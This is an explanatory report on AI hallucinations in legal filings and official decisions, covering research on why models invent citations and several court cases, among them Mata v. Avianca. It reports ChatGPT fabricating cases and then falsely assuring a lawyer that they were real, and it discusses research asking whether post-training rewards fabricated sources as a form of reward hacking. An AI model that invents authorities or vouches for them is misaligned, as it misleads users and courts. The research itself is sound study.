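# AI errors in court filings and government decisions: what happened, why the checks failed and what followed

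## How an invented source or a wrong output reaches an official document

Lawyers, litigants and public officials now draft many of their documents with language models, which are trained to continue text. A language model can write a convincing legal argument or official letter without looking anything up, and some of what it writes is false. Researchers call such output a hallucination, meaning a statement of fact that is wrong or has no source. Since 2023, courts in many countries have found hallucinated cases and quotations in filings, and similar inventions have turned up in tax assessments, police reports and judges' own orders. Well before 2023, some governments' automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or largely determines rulings on people's rights and duties, had produced large numbers of unlawful debts and false findings of fraud without generating any text.

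### What a citation is for, and what a signature certifies

Courts in common-law countries decide disputes partly by following earlier decisions, so a lawyer who argues for a rule has to cite the cases behind it. The Boston College Law Library divides a citation into three basic parts: the name of the case, its place in a multi-volume set (volume, publication, page) and a date. Affordable Learning Georgia, a free-textbook programme, gives the example *Vasquez v. Smith*, 259 Ga. App. 1 (2003). That decision begins on page 1 of volume 259 of a "reporter", a published series of court decisions, here from Georgia's appeals court. A second page number, called the pinpoint or "pincite", gives the page of the exact passage.

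Legal citations follow a standard format so that any reader can find the source quickly. Judges cannot redo the research behind every brief. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), England's High Court of Justice repeated another judge's remark that judges must be able to trust, "without question", that lawyers are honest and argue only what they can properly support.

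A signature turns that reliance into a legal duty. The US federal rule on signing, Rule 11, which Justia reproduces, requires at least one lawyer to sign every filing, or the litigant personally if they have no lawyer. Whoever presents the paper certifies its contents to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Under Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, a state version, the signer certifies, among other things, that existing law supports the legal claims or that there is a serious argument for changing it. The certification concerns the inquiry more than the result, so a lawyer who searched properly but got the law wrong has a stronger defence than one who never opened the case. The rule also applies to anyone who later argues from the paper, including a colleague who takes over a bad brief.

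England's High Court set a more specific duty, holding that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, such as the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and reputable publishers' databases. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research have the same duty, as they would with a trainee's work.

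### Why a public body must give reasons

A tax assessment or a benefit refusal is an administrative decision, a public body's ruling on someone's rights or duties. Many legal systems require the body to give reasons, though the extent of this duty varies. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for instance, requires the EU's own administration to do so. Reasons show the recipient what to contest and let a tribunal check whether the facts are right and whether the statute supports the conclusion. An invented source looks like a reason but serves neither purpose, and the recipient may spend a short appeal period searching for a ruling that does not exist.

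In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues that hallucinations hide how a system arrived at its output while fluent prose discourages anyone from asking, so the guarantees in two European laws may remain "largely formal". These are Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, on automated decisions, and Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, on transparency and human oversight of high-risk systems. Human oversight means that a person reviews the output and can correct or reject it before it takes effect. The argument is conceptual, but experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it, can test whether reviewers really do defer in this way.

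### Why language models invent references

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. In case citations, two names, a "v.", a number, an abbreviation, another number and a year recur in the same order, so the model easily learns the format, much as it learns spelling. But no pattern predicts which case begins on page 348 of volume 995, so a model that has not learned that fact can still produce a perfectly formed citation with the wrong content.

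Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this on a mathematical footing. The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, starts from an easier task than writing: sorting statements into valid ones and errors, when half the pile is true and half consists of random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can serve as the sorter, if one counts as valid every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They then prove that

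err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here *err* is the share of the model's own output that is false, *err_sort* is the share of statements it wrongly sorts as true or false, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is small, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small too. The model's rate of false output is therefore at least roughly twice its rate of sorting errors. The team also derives a simpler bound for arbitrary facts. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

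Thousands of documents may discuss a leading Supreme Court decision, while a trial court's ruling may appear in one or none. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl and colleagues, 2024) found that the models tested hallucinated least about the US Supreme Court, more about the federal appeals courts and most about the district courts, where most litigants appear. The study compared levels of court and did not count how often cases appeared in training data, so it is only suggestive evidence that models make more errors about cases they rarely saw in training.

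Hallucination is not inevitable, because a system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would therefore score an average of 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined gave no credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, compares two models on a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got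 more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 90%.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to base models and to versions of the same models after post-training, the later stage that turns them into assistants. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in the base models and 56.7% in the post-trained ones. Adding a request for citations to the prompt sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but not, on the whole, in the base models. The effect differed between the two groups by 47.8 percentage points, and a control prompt that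 asked only for a longer answer did not account for the difference. One possible explanation is that training had rewarded answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi does not regard this as proved, because simple obedience to the request would produce the same numbers and the models were fairly small. Lawyers naturally ask for authorities, which is the kind of request that increased fabrication in the post-trained models.

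### What search changes

Many products now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first fetches documents from a library and the model then uses them to write its answer. In *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, Ehrlich (2026), a lawyer who specialises in appeals, says the legal versions are a real improvement, because a model that can cite only cases in the database cannot make one up. It can still misstate what a real case decided, or put quotation marks around a sentence the court never wrote.

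Even the protection against invented cases depends on how tightly the software restricts the model. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may corrupt or fabricate reference details while processing search results, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found invented references in systems with web search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that newer models from three developers, when tested offline, cited far more than their predecessors and included more fake references. It conjectures that developers reward models during training for citing what they retrieve, and that the models keep citing when they have nothing to retrieve from.

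OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the Kalai work, notes that some questions have no available answer, however good the search. Such questions are common in litigation. For example, a lawyer with a weak argument asks for a case that supports it, and the correct answer may be that there is none.

### Five ways for a citation to be wrong

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors discussed in US court filings into five types. The examples below come from those filings, except the wrong page number, which the researchers planted in a real brief to test checking tools.

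| Type of error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)"; there is no such case | Looking up the citation |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* under a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Looking up the number and comparing names |
| Wrong page | A reference to page 514 of a decision became page 511 | The opinion, with its official page numbers |
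| Misquotation | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted a sentence about courts' power "to police themselves" from *Chambers v. NASCO*; those words are not in the decision as quoted | Word-for-word comparison with the opinion |
| Misrepresented holding | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule on proving the exact content of a defamatory statement; the opinion has nothing on the point | Reading the opinion |

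A database lookup catches non-existent cases and mismatched names, but checking for the other three types of error requires access to the opinion itself, as the same researchers explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Official page numbers are often available only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. CourtListener, the large free collection of US opinions, has gaps, so a failed search there does not prove that a case is fake. Checking is easier in Canada, where an Ontario tribunal observed that it takes "a simple search on CanLII", the country's free national database. Liu and colleagues doubt that an American court could reasonably assume that checking is so easy.

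The five types cover only citations. Ehrlich adds what he calls factual drift, in which a model changes a date, a contract sum or which party is the plaintiff over successive drafts, and nothing marks the change. For a government office, that may matter more than an error in a case reference. He also describes a brief of his own that cited one case three times. He had verified the first two mentions, but the third included an invented quotation that accurately summarised the holding. He caught it just before passing the brief on for filing. He explains that proofreading finds things that look wrong, but this quotation looked right, so only checking the source would reveal the error.

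### Systems that calculate instead of writing

The older automated decision systems produce wrong outputs without inventing precedents. A rule-based system applies instructions that someone wrote, such as reducing a payment by a set amount when income exceeds a certain figure. If the rule misstates the law, the software repeats the mistake in every file that meets the condition. A statistical system scores people by their resemblance to past cases, such as cases of fraud, and typically fails by flagging innocent people who share features with guilty ones.

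Rules, statistical scores and language models fail in different ways, so reviewers need to check them differently. A faulty rule can harm thousands of people, but once someone finds it, the office can in principle identify every file it affected. A statistical score may be right on average and still give an official no reason to offer the person concerned. Language-model errors are scattered, so one letter may be accurate and the next may contain a false date. A sample without errors is therefore only limited evidence that the rest are correct. An office can also use a rule or score to decide the outcome and a language model to draft the explanation, and a reviewer then has to check both.

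### The chain of checks

There are usually five points at which a person could stop a wrong output before it takes effect. The first check is the author, meaning the lawyer, litigant, police officer or caseworker who puts the text into a document. The second is the author's supervisor. English solicitors remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf, and the High Court told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures of their own and said it would ask in future cases whether they had. Self-represented litigants have no supervisor and often no access to a paid legal database.

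The third check is the opponent in a lawsuit or the recipient of an official decision. An opponent has a strong motive to look for errors, but someone must pay for the hours. A benefit claimant also has the motive but may lack the means. The fourth check is the decision-maker, the judge or official whose act gives the document its force. The last is an appeal, which helps only those who bring one in time. The order differs in government, where the recipient commonly sees the document after the decision-maker has adopted it. The author and the decision-maker may also be the same official, which leaves one fewer check.

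Liu and colleagues observe that when filers skip verification, the work moves to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges. Five people reviewing a document amount to five separate checks only if each of them goes to the source. If everyone assumes that somebody earlier did so, the document can collect several approvals without anyone having read the cited case.

Evidence on how these checks perform comes from several kinds of sources. Judgments and misconduct findings establish in detail what happened in one matter, but only where somebody noticed the error. Public inquiries can obtain internal records and follow an office's conduct over years. Incident registers count known cases, not the rate of error across all documents. Tests of tools measure error rates, but on material the testers chose. Experiments with reviewers can isolate why people miss errors, though usually with less at stake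 than in a real file.

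## Court judgments on lawyers: five case histories and two shorter ones

When a judge considers sanctioning a lawyer, the people involved usually have to give sworn accounts of how the document came about. The judgment can therefore show who typed the request into the AI tool, who was supposed to check the output, and what each of them did when somebody objected. The judgments below range from June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, to November 2026.

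### Mata v. Avianca (New York, 2023)

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), he turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family and assumed was "like a super search engine".

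The chat history that Schwartz later gave the court shows that he first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit, and it produced a general discussion without any cases. He then asked for case law "in support", for specific holdings and for more cases, and ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts of decisions that do not exist. Naboulsi's experiments, described above, later measured how much asking for citations can increase fabrication. Schwartz also asked for the citations to support his argument.

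Because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal district, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury. LoDuca testified that he had read it for "flow" and for large grammatical errors. He trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years, and did not open any of the cases or ask how Schwartz had found them, although he knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court.

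Avianca's lawyers found the problem within two weeks. They told the court in a five-page reply that they could not locate most of the cases, and listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but testified that he had still thought ChatGPT must be finding the cases somewhere, perhaps among unpublished decisions. Castel then searched for the cases himself, could not find several of them, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

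At some point Schwartz had looked for the main case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and found nothing. His testimony left it unclear whether he searched before filing the brief or only after the judge's order. LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on vacation. Schwartz was the one away, and Castel found that LoDuca had lied. On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written. It attached ChatGPT's excerpts as if they were court decisions and attributed them to an unnamed "online database".

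Reading even one of the invented decisions would have raised doubts. *Varghese* starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese, turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline refused to let him board, and breaks off without a conclusion. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as precedent. But *Varghese* also cites several real decisions by their correct names and numbers, for points those decisions never discuss. Anyone who had spot-checked only those numbers would have found genuine cases. The brief also mixed real and invented authorities. Of the real ones, one supported the point for which Schwartz cited it and a second did so in part.

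Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis. On 25 May he told the court that these assurances had misled him, which implied that he had asked before filing. On 6 June he said instead that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, and that the answer confirmed a suspicion he already had. Castel counted the change of story against him. In either version, the question was useless as a check, because the model produced the confirmation in the same way as the citation and neither man had a copy of the decision to compare it with.

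In that part of the United States, a judge who raises sanctions without a motion from the other side must find subjective bad faith, which requires more than carelessness. Castel found it for both men, relying partly on conscious avoidance, which means deliberately not confirming something one sees is very probably true. Schwartz had failed to find a case and kept quiet about it, and LoDuca had sworn to documents without making any inquiry. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem when Avianca's lawyers raised it, so the judgment concerns the two months of denial at least as much as the original brief. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a total of $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as an author.

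The lawyers who represented Schwartz and the firm at the sanctions stage accidentally listed three of the invented cases among the authorities in their brief, then caught and corrected the mistake themselves.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun (England, 2025)

The two English cases were unrelated except for the problems with their citations. An order by Sharp (2025), in *Alharoun v Qatar National Bank*, records that another judge referred both cases to her on 12 May 2025, under the court's power to discipline lawyers who appear before it. She and Mr Justice Johnson gave a joint judgment on 6 June.

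Frederick Ayinde was challenging the London Borough of Haringey over his housing. A charity, Haringey Law Centre, acted for him and hired a barrister who was still in pupillage, the last stage of training. Her written argument cited five cases that do not exist. The council's lawyers could not find them and asked for copies. In reply, the law centre referred to "cosmetic errors" and supplied none of the cases.

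The barrister denied having used AI to draft the argument. She told the court that she had copied the citations from her own list of cases, and later said that she might have picked up AI-generated summaries while searching the internet. The High Court did not believe her. It said she had either invented the citations deliberately or used a generative AI tool and lied about it, but it did not decide which. After the earlier hearing, Regan (2025) had written in *The insider* that there was "no accepted explanation" of where the cases came from. Ayinde appears in most accounts of AI in the courts, although no judge has found that an AI system wrote the citations.

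A barrister and a solicitor worked on the case, so two people should have checked the citations. The solicitor explained that the law centre did not verify authorities that a barrister supplied, and that it had never occurred to him that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist. Clients or charities pay for a specialist so that the solicitor need not redo the research, and this usually works. In this case, it meant that only the barrister could have known the citations were false before they reached the council.

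The court held that the barrister's conduct was serious enough to justify contempt proceedings, which can end in prison. It decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior and had lacked proper supervision. It referred her and the solicitor to their regulators.

In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He and his solicitor relied on 45 authorities in their papers. Eighteen did not exist, and many of the others did not contain the quoted words or did not support the argument. One citation attributed a decision to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the case. Al-Haroun accepted responsibility, as he had done the research himself using publicly available AI tools and online sources. His solicitor had put the results into the court papers without checking them.

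The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer should rely on his client for the accuracy of legal research. Al-Haroun, the client, had no training to judge the output, and the solicitor, who did, had not checked it. The court accepted that the solicitor had not known the cases were false, which ruled out contempt, but referred him to his regulator.

### Lacey v. State Farm (California, 2025)

Ellis George and the large international firm K&L Gates both represented the plaintiff in this insurance dispute. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge, as special master to manage part of the case. He was deciding what evidence the sides had to disclose and had asked for extra written argument.

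Wilner reconstructed the events in an order (C.D. Cal., 2025). A lawyer at Ellis George outlined the brief using several AI tools, including CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, which their makers sell for legal research, and Google's general-purpose Gemini. He sent the outline to K&L Gates, where lawyers worked it into the brief. He did not tell them that AI had produced it, and they did not ask. As far as Wilner could establish, nobody at either firm checked the research before filing. Because the lawyer mixed the output of several tools, the case is poor evidence against any particular one, but it shows that paying for specialist products did not remove the need to check.

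Above the Law's *Law Firms Use Artificial Intelligence To Earn Very Real $31K Sanction* (2025) reported that nine of the 27 citations were wrong and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner noticed those two and emailed the lawyers. K&L Gates sent back a revised brief that removed the two citations but still contained the other errors. An associate thanked him for catching the two and assured him that the firm had verified the rest. Wilner did not learn that AI was involved until he demanded a fuller explanation under oath.

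A judge had pointed out two faults, and the lawyers corrected only those. They treated each missing case as an isolated mistake, which would have been reasonable if a person had mistyped a volume number. But when AI has drafted an outline, one invented case is a reason to distrust every other citation in it. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know that AI had drafted theirs, and they would have found out if they had asked their colleagues at Ellis George.

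Wilner admitted that the cited decisions had persuaded him, or at least interested him, and that he came close to relying on them in an order. He looked them up because he wanted to learn more, which implies that he caught the error more through curiosity than routine. A judge who found the argument unremarkable might have had less reason to look up the cases.

According to the ABA Journal, he struck out the brief, refused the disclosure the plaintiff wanted and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, but did not penalise any individual lawyer because he considered the affair "a collective debacle".

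### Johnson v. Dunn (Alabama, 2025)

The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* could not claim, as Schwartz could, that they had never used ChatGPT before. They were partners at Butler Snow, a large firm defending Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system, against a lawsuit by a prisoner. According to *Johnson v. Dunn*, an entry in Legal AI Governance's tracker of such cases, the firm's AI policy dated from June 2023 and required written approval and independent verification. *When AI Policies Fail*, by the retired judge Artigliere (2025), points out that the firm also had an AI committee. The state had paid the firm more than $40 million since 2020.

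In May 2025 the firm filed two motions about evidence, one asking for permission to question a prisoner under oath. Matthew Reeves, a partner, had used ChatGPT to find supporting authorities and added them without checking. Two other partners, William Cranford and William Lunsford, put their names to the motions without checking what he had added. The prisoner's lawyers could not find the citations and told the court that the defence appeared to have invented them, possibly with AI. Five were fabricated, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

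Reeves admitted what he had done when the court demanded an explanation, yet the penalty was much more severe than in *Mata*, where a long denial had counted heavily. Judge Anna Manasco held that fabricating legal authority calls for "substantially greater accountability" than the reprimands and modest fines that courts had been imposing. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) quotes her on the firm's repeated warnings, which she thought made the lapse worse.

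Her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama (2025) publicly reprimanded all three partners for making false statements to the court, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. It released the firm and two other lawyers without sanction. Cranford and Lunsford had trusted their colleague, but they were still responsible for what they signed, and they received the same reprimand as the partner who had used ChatGPT.

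Butler Snow also had to find out whether its other filings had the same problem. It told the court that it had extensively reviewed its filings since April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the appeals court above them. Manasco cited the results of an independent investigation as her reason for not suspending the three lawyers from practice in her district. Such searches are useful evidence because they cover filings that nobody had objected to. Few of the other cases here involved a similar search.

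Butler Snow's policy relied on the person who wanted to use the tool both to ask for permission and to verify the output, a weakness that many firms' policies probably share. If Reeves said nothing, his colleagues had no reason to check these citations more carefully than any others.

### Leiske v. Kidd (Delaware, 2026)

In the Delaware case, the firm did arrange for other people to check its work. Richards, Layton & Finger, a prominent corporate firm, represented the plaintiffs in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. On 22 January 2026 it filed a brief defending a magistrate's decision in their favour. Five days later the defendants told the court that the brief contained invented citations, quotations and statements of law.

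According to Vice Chancellor Will (2026) in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the signing partner, Richard Rollo, admitted on 28 January that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements.

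Even after the correction, for example, the brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage a company nearly always have a financial stake aligned with it. Will found no such idea in the decision, which is about a person using company money for personal benefit. Removing the quotation marks had turned a misquotation into a misrepresented holding, which left the brief just as wrong and harder to check.

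The defendants' lawyers did go through it, and wrote to the court again. On 29 January, Rollo insisted that the cited authorities "are real" and supported his arguments. He accused the other side of seeking a "litigation advantage" and complained that they should have discussed the matter with him first. Courts often require lawyers to confer before bringing a dispute to a judge, but Will saw no place for that here, because lawyers cannot negotiate over whether a false citation should stay before a court. Her reasoning matters for opponents generally, because a private warning would have let Rollo fix the brief but left the judge unaware that she might already have read false statements of law.

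Will decided the fee dispute in the plaintiffs' favour on 2 February but left the question of the brief open. In July she ordered Rollo and the firm to explain who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, whether the paralegal's edits had reached the final version, and why Rollo had removed the quotation marks but kept the claims. Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reported that the lawyer and the firm apologised and asked her not to impose sanctions. Another firm then asked to submit information about what it called inconsistencies in their account, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions*.

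*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises Will's final ruling of 13 November, which gave the answers. Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product that the firm had not approved for general use. He had used it to help draft and condense arguments. He gave the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review.

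Brinsa adds that the cited cases were real, although Will had written in July of "non-existent citations". If Brinsa is right, anyone who only confirmed that each case existed would have passed the brief. It is not clear from his summary how much the two checkers verified, or whether they had been told that an AI tool had rewritten the text. The checkers were also junior to the author. A paralegal who doubts a partner's description of a case has to raise it with the partner, and this partner was the firm's authority on AI.

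Brinsa also reports that a firm policy from July 2025 required an experienced lawyer, in this case Rollo himself, to review AI output for accuracy, and that more than 200 employees had completed training in AI ethics. Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally. She spared the firm because she considered its safeguards exceptional circumstances, which relieve a firm of joint responsibility under Delaware's Rule 11. She did not order Rollo to take another ethics course because he had already taken several and led the firm's internal training.

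The policies at Butler Snow and Richards Layton had similar legal effects. Manasco cited Butler Snow's warnings as a reason for imposing more than a fine on the individuals, and Will cited Richards Layton's as a reason to excuse the firm. Neither policy stopped the filing, so a firm's interest in having a policy only partly matches its clients' interest in accurate briefs.

### Invented testimony in a New Mexico murder appeal

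All the errors so far concerned the law, but in 2026 a defence lawyer in New Mexico, Stephen Aarons, filed an appeal brief with false facts about a trial. His client, Oscar Renee Sandoval, was appealing against a life sentence and a conviction for murdering the mother of his children. According to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other material from the case and expected "a bulletproof summary". The brief contained police testimony that nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist. The court singled out its description of the shooter's clothes as dark pants and a white shirt.

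NetForLawyers, a legal training company, reports that the brief also attributed invented testimony to at least one real witness, and that the state's Supreme Court discovered the fabrications. Invented testimony is probably more dangerous when the witness is real, because a reader who checks the witness list will find the name.

The only reliable way to catch these errors was to check the official trial record, which Aarons needed to read anyway to argue that something had gone wrong at trial. A case-law database could not have exposed any of them. ChatGPT had access to the trial material but summarized it wrongly, and retrieval does not fix that kind of error. Aarons told Reuters that he had made an honest mistake and had not understood how far AI could invent facts. The judges found that he had shown neither remorse nor concern for his client, held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and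 referred him to the disciplinary board. A public defender took over the appeal.

### The NCOSE lawyers' corrected brief

Lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, worked with a local attorney, Jason Guinasso, to represent a woman who was suing brothels in Nevada. After Judge Andrew Gordon dismissed claims against one defendant, the lawyers asked him to reconsider. *ai hallucinations* (Masnick, 2026) quotes at length from Gordon's order on what followed.

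Guinasso had relied on AI. He and the NCOSE lawyer Hirsch agreed that NCOSE's lawyers, six of whom were on the case, were supposed to double-check his citations. The defendant's written opposition pointed out non-existent sources, false quotations and cases that did not support the argument. The plaintiff's side called these objections "quibbling", and its reply brief contained further misquotations. Hirsch later told the judge that the NCOSE lawyers had not read the opposition brief, although they had reviewed a draft reply that mentioned the challenge to their citations.

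About a month after the defendant had reported errors in the reply as well, Hirsch drafted an amended motion. It cited one case, *Cross*, that does not exist, and another, *Marcum*, for a point it does not address. Gordon treated both as errors that the lawyers had left uncorrected. The passages Masnick quotes identify only one fake case in the corrected brief, although his headline refers to "more fake cases".

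Both citations supported a central argument in the motion, that under Nevada law a threat makes a contract void from the start rather than just open to cancellation. Hirsch maintained that the argument was still valid without them. The plaintiff's new local lawyer then conceded that he could find no existing Nevada law to support it. Correcting the motion honestly would have meant giving up part of the argument, which may be why deleting the false cases was harder than it looked. Gordon struck out the faulty filings, refused to reconsider and ordered NCOSE and Guinasso's firm to pay the defendant's reasonable legal fees.

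### Which checks failed

The table covers four of the five checks described earlier. It leaves out the fifth, an appeal against the resulting decision, because somebody found the false material before a court relied on it in a ruling.

| Case | Author | Supervisor, co-signer or assigned checker | Opponent | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Failed: searched for a case, found nothing, kept quiet | Failed: read the brief for style | Caught it | Confirmed it by searching |
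| *Ayinde* | Failed: gave no credible source for the cases | Failed: law centre did not check the barrister's authorities | Caught it | Acted on it |
| *Al-Haroun* | Failed: client trusted online and AI research | Failed: solicitor adopted the research unchecked | Unclear | Caught it |
| *Lacey* | Failed: passed on an unchecked outline | Failed twice, in the original and the revised brief | Did not find it first | Caught two errors, then asked for sworn accounts |
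| *Johnson* | Failed: ignored the verification rule | Failed: two partners relied on a third | Caught it | Acted on it |
| *Leiske* | Failed: did not verify before filing | Failed: junior lawyer and paralegal let errors through | Caught it, twice | Confirmed that errors remained |
| New Mexico appeal | Failed: did not compare the summary with the record | None reported | Unclear | Caught it, according to NetForLawyers |
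| NCOSE | Failed: over-relied on AI | Failed: six lawyers, no effective check | Caught it, twice | Found errors still in the amended motion |

The failures are in the first two columns and the successes in the last two, partly because an error leads to a judgment only if somebody notices it. There is no judgment if a colleague corrects a false citation before filing, or if everyone misses it. We therefore can't tell from these eight cases how often opponents or judges catch errors, or whether supervisors usually miss them. Several of the cases involved large sums or strong feelings, and most of the opponents had lawyers with time to look up citations. An unrepresented opponent might well have accepted the same briefs.

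The lawyers' thinking is even harder to establish. Wilner based his account of *Lacey* on the sworn statements of the people involved, all of whom had reason to present the episode as an accident. Schwartz changed his story within two weeks, and the court in *Ayinde* rejected the barrister's explanation but could not supply another. Schwartz's chat history is better evidence, because it preserves the wording of his requests from before anyone had accused him. But the screenshots he gave the court were undated, so they don't show when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

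## Findings against prosecutors, police and judges

In most of the lawyers' cases, the opponent or the judge found the false citations. Prosecutors, police officers and judges now write with language models too, and when they introduce an error, fewer people can stop it. A defendant may wait months to see a prosecutor's reasons. If the error is in a judge's order, one of the parties usually has to point it out.

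### A federal lawyer's "unfinalized" draft

US attorney's offices prosecute federal crimes and also defend the government in civil lawsuits. Rudy Renfer had worked in the office for eastern North Carolina for 17 years when he defended the government against a claim by Derence Fivehouse. Fivehouse, who was representing himself, was challenging a change to the medication covered by TRICARE, the military health programme. In December 2025 he asked the court to add material to the official record of that decision, and Renfer filed a brief opposing the request.

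Fivehouse replied that Renfer's brief contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented the cases it cited. Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers checked and agreed in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. The three decisions he discusses are all real, so looking up their names would not have revealed the errors. Renfer had quoted the phrases "mere allegations" and "must have considered" from *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Aracoma Coal*, but neither appears in that decision. He had also cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295.

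Renfer first told the court in writing that the errors were "clerical" and that he had accidentally filed an "unfinalized draft document". At a hearing on 10 March 2026 he read out an apology that also didn't mention AI. He admitted using AI only when Numbers took him through the false passages one by one. He then testified that on 22 December he had saved another document over his draft, "panicked" and used AI to catch up. He filed the brief the next day. Numbers did not believe this account, because Renfer still had more than a week before the 30 December deadline.

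Renfer's superiors had not uncovered the AI use either. The head of the civil division asked for more time to answer Fivehouse's allegations because Renfer was abroad, and decided that Renfer himself needed to prepare the answer. That was understandable, as he knew the brief best, but it left the office dependent on his account of his own mistakes. His superiors found his written explanation "unusual" and contacted the Justice Department's ethics office, but the US attorney told the court that he first heard about the AI use during the testimony.

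Numbers found that Renfer submitted the false material "knowingly and intentionally". He reasoned partly that Renfer meant to use an AI tool and file the result, and that invented authority is now a foreseeable consequence. On that reasoning alone, almost any lawyer who filed an unchecked AI draft would have acted intentionally. The concealment and the unlikely story about the deadline are stronger evidence of dishonesty, although they mostly show what Renfer knew after Fivehouse objected.

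Numbers also thought Renfer's legal arguments were valid, despite the invented support for them. He therefore relied on the court's inherent authority to punish abuse of its process instead of Rule 11, which concerns whether legal claims have a basis. He reprimanded Renfer publicly but did not fine him, because losing his job had already cost Renfer more than the usual fine. According to the ABA Journal, Renfer had told the court he intended to resign, but the department fired him first.

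The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, its internal ethics watchdog, published two anonymised findings about AI on 17 November 2026. In one, a lawyer drafted a filing with AI, included invented quotations and then misled the court about it. The office concluded that the lawyer had acted "knowingly and intentionally". Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026) relays Bloomberg Law's observation that this finding matches the Renfer case. The link is Bloomberg's inference, though a strong one. In the other, a lawyer uploaded documents to a public AI program in breach of a protective order, which the office considered "reckless".

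Neither finding is a final penalty. Both lawyers' cases went to another unit of the department, which can make recommendations to the state bars, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026).
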